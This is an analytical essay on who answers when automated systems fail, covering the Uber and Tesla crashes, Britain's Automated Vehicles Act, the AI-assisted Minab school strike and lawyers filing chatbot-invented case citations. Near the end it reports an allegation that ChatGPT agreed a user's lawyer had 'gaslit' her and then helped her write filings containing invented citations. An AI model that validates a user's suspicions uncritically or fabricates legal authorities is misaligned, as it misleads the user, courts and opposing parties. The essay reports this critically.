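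The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked up before the alert, about a second before impact, so it gave her no new information. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes, which Uber's system switched off whenever it took control. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on, so the conflict was fixable.

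An earlier warning might have been enough for Vasquez too. According to the NTSB's figures, a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. Volvo's warning would have sounded at 2.5 seconds, which is very late for someone looking down. An alert when the label first changed would have left about three seconds to react. But labels probably change often on an ordinary drive, and a driver who hears an alert every few minutes for no reason soon starts to ignore them.

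### Who answered in Arizona

Vasquez had a weak defence on the facts. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

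It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after a complaint. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that its drivers, the last safeguard, were unreliable. The NTSB also blamed Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg for crossing where she did while impaired by drugs.

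These findings did not determine who was liable. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The county attorney had taken the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

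Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this outcome, because Vasquez did fail at her one job. But it seems wrong that only she faced a criminal court. Uber could give a technical or commercial reason for each of its decisions, such as avoiding false alarms, preventing radar interference or running more cars with the same staff. Together, these decisions left one bored employee as the only protection against errors that the company expected its software to make. A prosecutor would have struggled to hold any one manager responsible for that combination, because so many people had contributed to it.

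### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla did face a jury in a Florida case over another death. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, with his foot still on the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

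McGee settled separately with the victims' side. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the losses at about $129 million. Tesla owes about $43 million of that and does not have to pay McGee's share of about $86 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which serve to punish a defendant. The total award was $329 million, according to CBT News.

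The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings and that Autopilot's design was defective because it let drivers switch it on where it was not suited to the road, checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and braked automatically only for objects in the car's own lane. They also said that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. According to Fortune (2025), McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much," and said he had believed the car would warn him of anything it detected ahead.

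At 62 mph, the Tesla would cover 350 feet in just under four seconds. If it could brake as hard as the Volvo in Tempe, McGee would have had to hit the pedal within about 2.3 seconds of the first radar contact to stop in time. An alert driver could do that after a prompt warning, but a man feeling around for his phone might not. Radar also picks up signs, railings and other parked cars, so a contact at 350 feet does not prove that the software had identified a danger. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the car to respond to that contact.

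### Tesla's case that the driver alone was responsible

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". McGee was speeding and had overridden the car's cruise control by pressing the accelerator. He had neither read nor followed Tesla's warnings, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not found one with all the features they wanted. It argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that makers will hold such features back if they have to pay for crashes caused by the reckless few.

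Tesla's best argument concerns the accelerator, because Autopilot did not choose McGee's speed and a car that does not respond to the pedal creates its own dangers. The comparison with other cars is less persuasive, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap precaution. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have required no new sensor, and Uber's software already would not start outside its mapped routes. McGee's recklessness also does not rule out that Tesla contributed to the crash. The jurors assigned him two-thirds of the fault, so they evidently accepted most of what Tesla said about him.

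It may also have mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, which involved a driver who had been drinking. The jurors in that trial readily cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car, read its manual or agreed to supervise it. The argument that the driver should have known better is much weaker against a bystander than against a driver who sues.

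### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs needed the car's "snapshot" to show what Autopilot had detected. A Tesla compiles this package of sensor and computer data after a crash and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs started asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers under two identification numbers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one.

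The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that the car had transmitted it. Tesla had held the data since the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence and trying to delete it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom either to enter judgment against the company or to treat the defect as proved. Tesla called its failure to produce the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, an oversight.

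Bloom refused both requests in April 2025. She wrote that she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information" (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). She found the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the resulting fees and costs. Electrek (2025), working from the trial transcript, describes years of "deception and misdirection", which is close to what the plaintiffs alleged and Bloom declined to find. Some coverage also links the case to an October 2025 court finding that Tesla had deliberately disregarded orders to produce documents. But the October order, which CleanTechnica (2025) quotes, applied Florida's state court rules, and *Benavides* was in federal court.

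Even if the milder finding is right, Tesla held the only full record of what its system had detected and told the victims' lawyers that the record did not exist. The lawyers obtained it because the police had kept the hardware and they could afford forensic experts. A family without the hardware or the money for experts would have had little evidence at trial to counter Tesla's claim that the driver was distracted.

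### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those states backed Tesla in a joint brief in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also backed Tesla, and its page on the case lists the appeal as pending.

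The punitive award looks more likely to be overturned than the finding of fault. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and Tesla says that a Florida appeal court found such evidence lacking on a nearly identical record in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025). As a fallback, the states ask for a cap on punitive damages of three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million, but would leave its 33% share of the fault unchanged.

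### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Arizona and Florida, responsibility was decided years after the crashes. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, tries to settle most of it beforehand. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, meaning they can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. A company must answer to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge".

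When such a car is about to reach a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. Before authorising the car, the government must be satisfied that people will notice the demand, that the period is long enough for them to prepare and take over, and that the car will keep driving safely in the meantime. The car must also be able to cope if nobody responds, for instance by stopping with its hazard lights on.

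| Stage | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| Self-driving feature on, no demand issued | The company |
| Demand issued, period still running | The company |
| User takes control before the period ends | The user, from that moment |
| Period ends without a response | The user, though the car must still deal with the situation safely |

The first two rows in effect give the user immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, such as for speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity does not cover matters like insurance or being drunk in the driver's seat. Compensation is separate. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

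Like any escalation threshold, a transition demand can fail to trigger when it should. Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the British rules, a user-in-charge who never received a demand keeps their immunity, so the company that designed the warning bears the risk that it won't appear.

But the Act would not have helped Vasquez or McGee. The government could not have authorised either car, because both depended on a human watching the road, and in Britain a driver using assistance remains fully responsible. For such cars, the Act's main effect is to ban marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car drives itself. A British regulator could one day decide whether the name "Autopilot" breaks that rule.

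Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it cannot take effect without detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring in the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no driver in Britain has the immunity yet. The pilots will not test the handover, because no one will be in the driver's seat to receive a demand.

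### Whether a handover can be fair

Drivers are slow to take back control, and some are much slower than others. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers who were asked to resume control with no emergency took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that after taking back control, drivers could need up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. These times may be longer than on a road because a simulator carries no real danger, but the differences between drivers are unlikely to disappear.

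International rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways generally make the car wait at least ten seconds after a demand that the driver take over before it starts to stop by itself. Ten seconds would be too short for the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and it is far too long for a sudden hazard. The radar on Uber's car had a range of up to 180 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in about nine seconds. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, too late to give the driver a reasonable time to take over.

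So a handover can be fair only for limits that the car can predict well ahead, such as the end of a motorway or approaching heavy rain. The car has to deal with anything sudden itself, as the Act requires during the handover period. A company that uses the demand to hand emergencies to the user is asking for the impossible, as Uber did with its one-second pause.

With that restriction, the arrangement is reasonably fair to someone who has stopped watching the road. The law allows them to do so as long as they stay awake and able to respond. If they miss the car's loud, repeated demand to take over, the car should stop without hurting anyone, and they answer for what follows, perhaps for blocking a lane.

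A user who responds to the demand at once loses the immunity when they take the wheel, possibly half a minute before they can steer steadily. If they drift into another car in that time, a prosecutor can charge them with careless driving. The court would ordinarily ask what a competent and careful driver would have done, and it could allow for the fact that the user had been reading a moment earlier. But the Act gives them no fixed grace period, and they might have been safer ignoring the demand and letting the car stop by itself.

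## The strike on the school in Minab

Military planners can have years to check a building before a strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 or more, and other counts run as high as 175.

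The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

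### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the cause. On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation. Four days later The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary finding inside the military, the United States was responsible and the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. By June, according to Airwars, the government had officially said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the naval base.

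A general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, led an independent investigation. Central Command received the findings in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, according to CNN reporting summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. Another said, in the CNN report carried by KEYT, that the two inquiries could not run at the same time and that the failures needed more study because they went back years. Those reasons could explain a delay in assigning fault, but they hardly explain the refusal to confirm whose missiles hit the school.

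Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November. The account below therefore relies mainly on anonymous officials. Some took part in the inquiry and should know its contents, but they may also want to steer blame towards one office or away from another.

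### The old entry and the analyst's note

Long before a war, the US military draws up lists of fixed sites it might attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the process, based on interviews with former military leaders. Analysts pick each site using intelligence and satellite images, military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anyone had identified the building as a school, it would have come off the list.

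The lists depend on a database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. Bloomberg reported in late June 2026 that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes that reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The article's headline refers to a note that the building was a school, but its text mentions only "changes". The discrepancy matters because a note about a school should have removed the target, while a note about a new wall would have called for another look.

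The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Someone probably trusted the label in the database without checking whether the pictures still matched it. People also disagreed about what the building was supposed to be. One source told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

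Several checks might have caught the error.

| Check | What it could have caught | What sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Updating MIDB after the 2019 note | The building's change of use | The analyst's tool had no link to MIDB, and nobody entered the change |
| Target vetting, an optional test of the underlying intelligence | An old or unsupported entry | Unclear whether Central Command did it |
| Final review before the strike | The wall and separate entrance | Unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images |
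| Civilian-protection team | A school on public maps | Nobody from the team checked the site |
| Maven, the military's targeting software | Conflicts between data sources | Some staff expected it to find them |

Cuts that removed about 90% of civilian-protection staff across the military had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Under the earlier plan, the team would have mapped where civilians lived and worked, and updated the no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Former staff naturally think their programme would have helped. Critics had argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting rules already protected civilians, and that more oversight might slow commanders down. In Minab those rules did not protect the school, even though finding it would have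 taken little more than a look at a public map.

### What Maven did

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Palantir, a data analysis company, has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Commanders can select a target there, choose a weapon and order the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was added to the system in late 2024, and that users could generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. Air Force Times reports that the software also drafted a legal justification for each strike.

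Sources disagree about how much of this mattered in Minab. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the naval compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software that ranks targets from an old list can recommend a site it didn't find itself. The recommendation will then repeat any mistake in the list.

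Maven drew on more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's September investigation for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Someone with that belief would see a target without an alert as one that had passed a check. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff were relying on an assurance that the software may never have provided.

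Speed is a less convincing explanation for this strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Reviewers could not have given much thought to a target that appeared on the second day and was attacked within the hour, but they had years to review a fixed building on the first day's list. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting before the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence.

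### Doubt that never reached the target

According to Bloomberg, the organisation's own records contained a reason for doubt, but nobody added it to the target's entry. The officer who approved the strike would have seen the target listed as a naval facility, with nothing to contradict that.

CNN's sources gave a worse account, saying that senior commanders caused the strike by ignoring warnings, for "expediency", that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date. The commanders' responsibility depends largely on how specific those warnings were. An alert that nobody had checked this particular building since 2019 would have required a response, while a general notice that many entries were old would have been closer to the disclaimer under a chatbot's reply. The two accounts may describe different people, since a commander could have ignored a general warning without ever hearing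 of the analyst's note.

Displaying a confidence score beside each target would not have been enough, because such a score can be far too high. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force program for recognizing missiles. The program had learned from sensor data that showed a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

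The program's confidence was useless because conditions had changed since its training. The building in Minab had also changed since someone wrote the entry, so any score calculated from that entry would have repeated the error. No public account gives a confidence score for the school, so it isn't known whether Maven displayed one.

The date on which someone last confirmed the building's use, along with any notes about it from other systems, would have been a simpler and more useful signal. The military could then base an escalation threshold on the age of that confirmation, so that no one could approve a target near homes or schools unless someone had confirmed its use within, say, the past year. If a fresh check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 people. That is little work for a campaign with months of preparation, though commanders could not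 do it for targets that appear and disappear within a day.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An automatic comparison with public maps would probably have caught this mistake. But some staff already believed Maven was doing such checks, so a new one will help only if they know exactly what it covers.

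### Where people place the blame

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered the intelligence and analysed the images, and say AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a human analyst. Their account of how the building got onto the list is credible. Their claim about AI is weaker, since Maven was in use and nobody has reported that it raised an alert. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's AI has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Albergotti was also writing in March, before Bloomberg reported that staff were relying on the software to find bad data. If people skipped a check because they thought the software had done it, the error came partly from them and partly from the system's design.

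The law professor Rebecca Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), she argues that the decision process was deeply flawed whether or not it included AI, and that the department had scrapped the practices designed to prevent such mistakes. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so she sees no general conflict between care and military effectiveness.

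Her explanation fits the reported facts best. The unlinked tool, the optional vetting and the tiny protection team all resulted from choices about how to organise the work. But an institution is a clear case of many hands, and blaming it can spare the officials who cut the team or left the databases unconnected.

According to Kalinin, Palantir said that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. The first claim is reasonable if Central Command knew the product's limits, but much less so if Palantir led staff to think that Maven would find stale data. No public document establishes what the company told them. A lawsuit would be difficult in any case because, as Crootof notes, military contractors are shielded from product liability. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision,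 a contractor generally escapes liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. Because of the last condition, Palantir's warnings would be important evidence.

A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Such missions usually apply a lower standard than criminal courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same article reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that does not establish whether the human had any reason to doubt the target.

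### The duty to verify

The main rule is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, taking account of both military and humanitarian needs. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Feasibility is fairly easy to judge here because the building was stationary and American satellites could photograph it.

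Article 52 of the same treaty also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a place such as a school is not being used for military purposes. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, likewise requires planners to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither presumption helps much if planners never learn of the doubt. An entry that lists a site as a "naval facility" is information indicating a military target, even if the entry is wrong.

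US policy on autonomous weapons adds little. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, governs weapons, particularly those that can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires both realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Maven recommends targets to people, who then send a missile to fixed coordinates. The directive does not require targeting software to display the age of its evidence or a tested confidence score.

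### Why there may be no one to convict

An attack on a school is a war crime only if the attacker had a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a person who believes a school is a naval building does not intend to attack a school. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of that court. Other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk of hitting civilians and going ahead anyway. Carelessness is not enough under either standard. Crootof accepts this and writes that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody should be criminally liable.

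Investigators can still use carelessness as evidence. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can help prove intent or recklessness. It also argues that the failure in Minab was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny having accepted the risk. That argument goes too far if the approving officer saw only a clean entry in the database. It is much more persuasive if CNN's sources are right and commanders chose to disregard warnings about old intelligence.

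Criminal guilt is only one way of answering for the strike, and the others ask for different proof.

| Form of responsibility | What someone must show | If everyone honestly believed it was a naval building |
|---|---|---|
| Individual war crime | Intent or, before some courts, recklessness | No one is guilty |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | No one is guilty, because there is no underlying crime |
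| Military discipline | Neglect of a duty the person knew or should have known | Still possible |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | Still possible if they omitted feasible checks |

A commander who approves a target has a personal duty to verify it, and American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it results from neglect. But command responsibility does not make a general guilty of every mistake his subordinates make. After a US aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. It offered $6,000 to the family of each person killed.

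Ignorance is a weaker defense for a state than for an individual. A criminal court considers one person's state of mind, and the officer who approved the strike may never have heard of the 2019 note. But the analyst who wrote it also worked for the United States, and a government can hardly claim that it could not have known what its own employee had recorded. Human Rights Watch (2026) concludes that the strike violated the laws of war and was not "a blameless mistake". Joseph Orenstein, in a legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), goes further, calling the failure to keep the intelligence current and verified a separate violation of Article 57.

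Crootof sees a legal loophole because a state is not responsible for an accident that involves no breach of international law. On the reported facts of Minab, the larger gap is in enforcement. American courts are largely closed to claims over combat abroad, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Iran sued in that court, relying partly on a 1955 treaty with the United States, and in 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The US withdrew from the treaty in 2018, so that route is no longer available for the families in Minab. Crootof proposes a compensation scheme for wartime accidents that would pay victims without requiring proof of a crime. Families would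 not have to prove what an officer saw on a screen, though the government would still need to investigate that to prevent another mistake.

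## Court filings with invented citations

The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the officer who approved the strike. A lawyer who uses a chatbot does see a warning, but only a general one. The same line, "AI can make mistakes", appears whether the chatbot returns a real precedent, a real case with a made-up quotation, or a case that no court ever decided.

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyer filed material that ChatGPT had written, and neither the other side nor the judge, Kevin Castel, could find seven of the cases it cited. Castel ordered the lawyer to produce them. According to the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and filed the result. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".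 Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that in June 2023 he imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. By then their opponents had told them that these particular cases could not be found, which was a much better warning than ChatGPT's disclaimer.

### What the English court expects of lawyers

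In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde was suing the London borough of Haringey over temporary housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist and described a council's power to provide housing as a duty. When Haringey's solicitor said he couldn't find the cases, Ayinde's side called them "cosmetic errors".

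The barrister denied using AI. The court reasoned that either she had cited fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The court decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because of questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. A court assistant listed 45 citations in his side's papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, using AI tools and other online sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The court took this as a sign that the solicitor had not known about the false citations, since nobody trying to deceive the judge would have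 chosen that case.

| Person | Part in the filing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ayinde's barrister | Cited the five cases | £2,000 in costs, referral to her regulator |
| Paralegal at Ayinde's law centre | Passed on messages as instructed | Not at fault |
| The paralegal's supervising solicitor | Did not check the cases, approved the "cosmetic errors" email | Referral to his regulator |
| Al-Haroun's solicitor | Filed his client's research unchecked | Referral to his regulator |
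| Al-Haroun's barrister | Advised against the application but did not point out the fakes | No referral |

The law centre, a charity with few staff, also had to pay £2,000. It had never routinely checked barristers' citations.

The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as an official database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They have the same duty, and remain responsible for the research, when a trainee, a client or anyone else did it. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their colleagues comply, and in future cases the court may ask whether they did.

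A court can order a lawyer to pay the other side's wasted costs for carelessness alone. Contempt, which carries up to two years in prison, requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. A lawyer who deliberately tries to pervert the course of justice can in theory face life imprisonment.

### The count and the penalties in late 2026

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American. Charlotin cautions that the list does not track all fake citations, and judges have probably become better at spotting them, so the growth does not measure how often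 lawyers file them.

Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in the database, which marks only 116 of them as professional sanctions. The 587 include four entries for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Another 885 American entries concern people who represented themselves.

The median payment among American lawyers who had to pay was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the judge found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported was a cover-up. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) reports a similar case in Delaware, where lawyers removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

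Some judges have imposed penalties beyond fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Invented material has also appeared in criminal cases. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal for a convicted murderer contained police testimony that ChatGPT made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

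Several judges have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly. This is sensible because an early admission saves the other side much of the cost of proving that a cited case does not exist.

### Why the lawyer almost always answers

Courts do not have time to research every citation, so they rely on the person who signs the filing. An English lawyer can check that a cited judgment exists by looking it up free of charge on the National Archives website, whereas a radiologist has no public register that shows whether a shadow is a tumour. It takes longer to read the case and see whether it supports the argument, and many of the real cases in Al-Haroun's papers did not support the points they were cited for.

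Lawyers still need to check the output of paid specialist tools. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that legal research tools that search a database before answering still produced hallucinations (plausible but false statements) at rates of 17% to 33%. These products may have improved since the tests.

The case for checking is strong under the Learned Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. Suppose a brief relies on five answers from a research tool, and each has a 17% chance of containing a false statement. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Checking all five takes two hours at $300 an hour, which is $600. If a false statement costs the opponent and the court $6,000 in wasted time, the expected loss is about $3,600, six times the cost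 of checking. Skipping the check would be reasonable only if the tool was wrong in no more than about one answer in fifty. Even if only a third of the flawed briefs cause any loss, the expected loss is about $1,200, twice the cost of checking.

That calculation uses the loss to everyone else, which a selfish lawyer would ignore. If judges catch one flawed brief in ten and the penalty is the median $3,000, the expected penalty for not checking is about $180, less than the $600 cost of checking. Suspension and public embarrassment add to the penalty, but this gap may help explain why modest fines have not stopped the practice.

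The professional rule is stricter than the formula because, under *Ayinde*, a lawyer must check a tool's answers even if only one in a thousand is wrong. Such checking may eventually seem wasteful for routine work, although by then software could probably confirm that a case exists at almost no cost.

### The insurer that sued OpenAI

Nobody in *Mata* or *Ayinde* asked the chatbot's maker to pay. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) argues that this failure is general and that the courts have put everyone on notice except the AI companies.

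In the United States, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for court filings that a user wrote with ChatGPT. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had, so she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings, at least one of which contained an invented citation. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts these allegations, which no court has tested.

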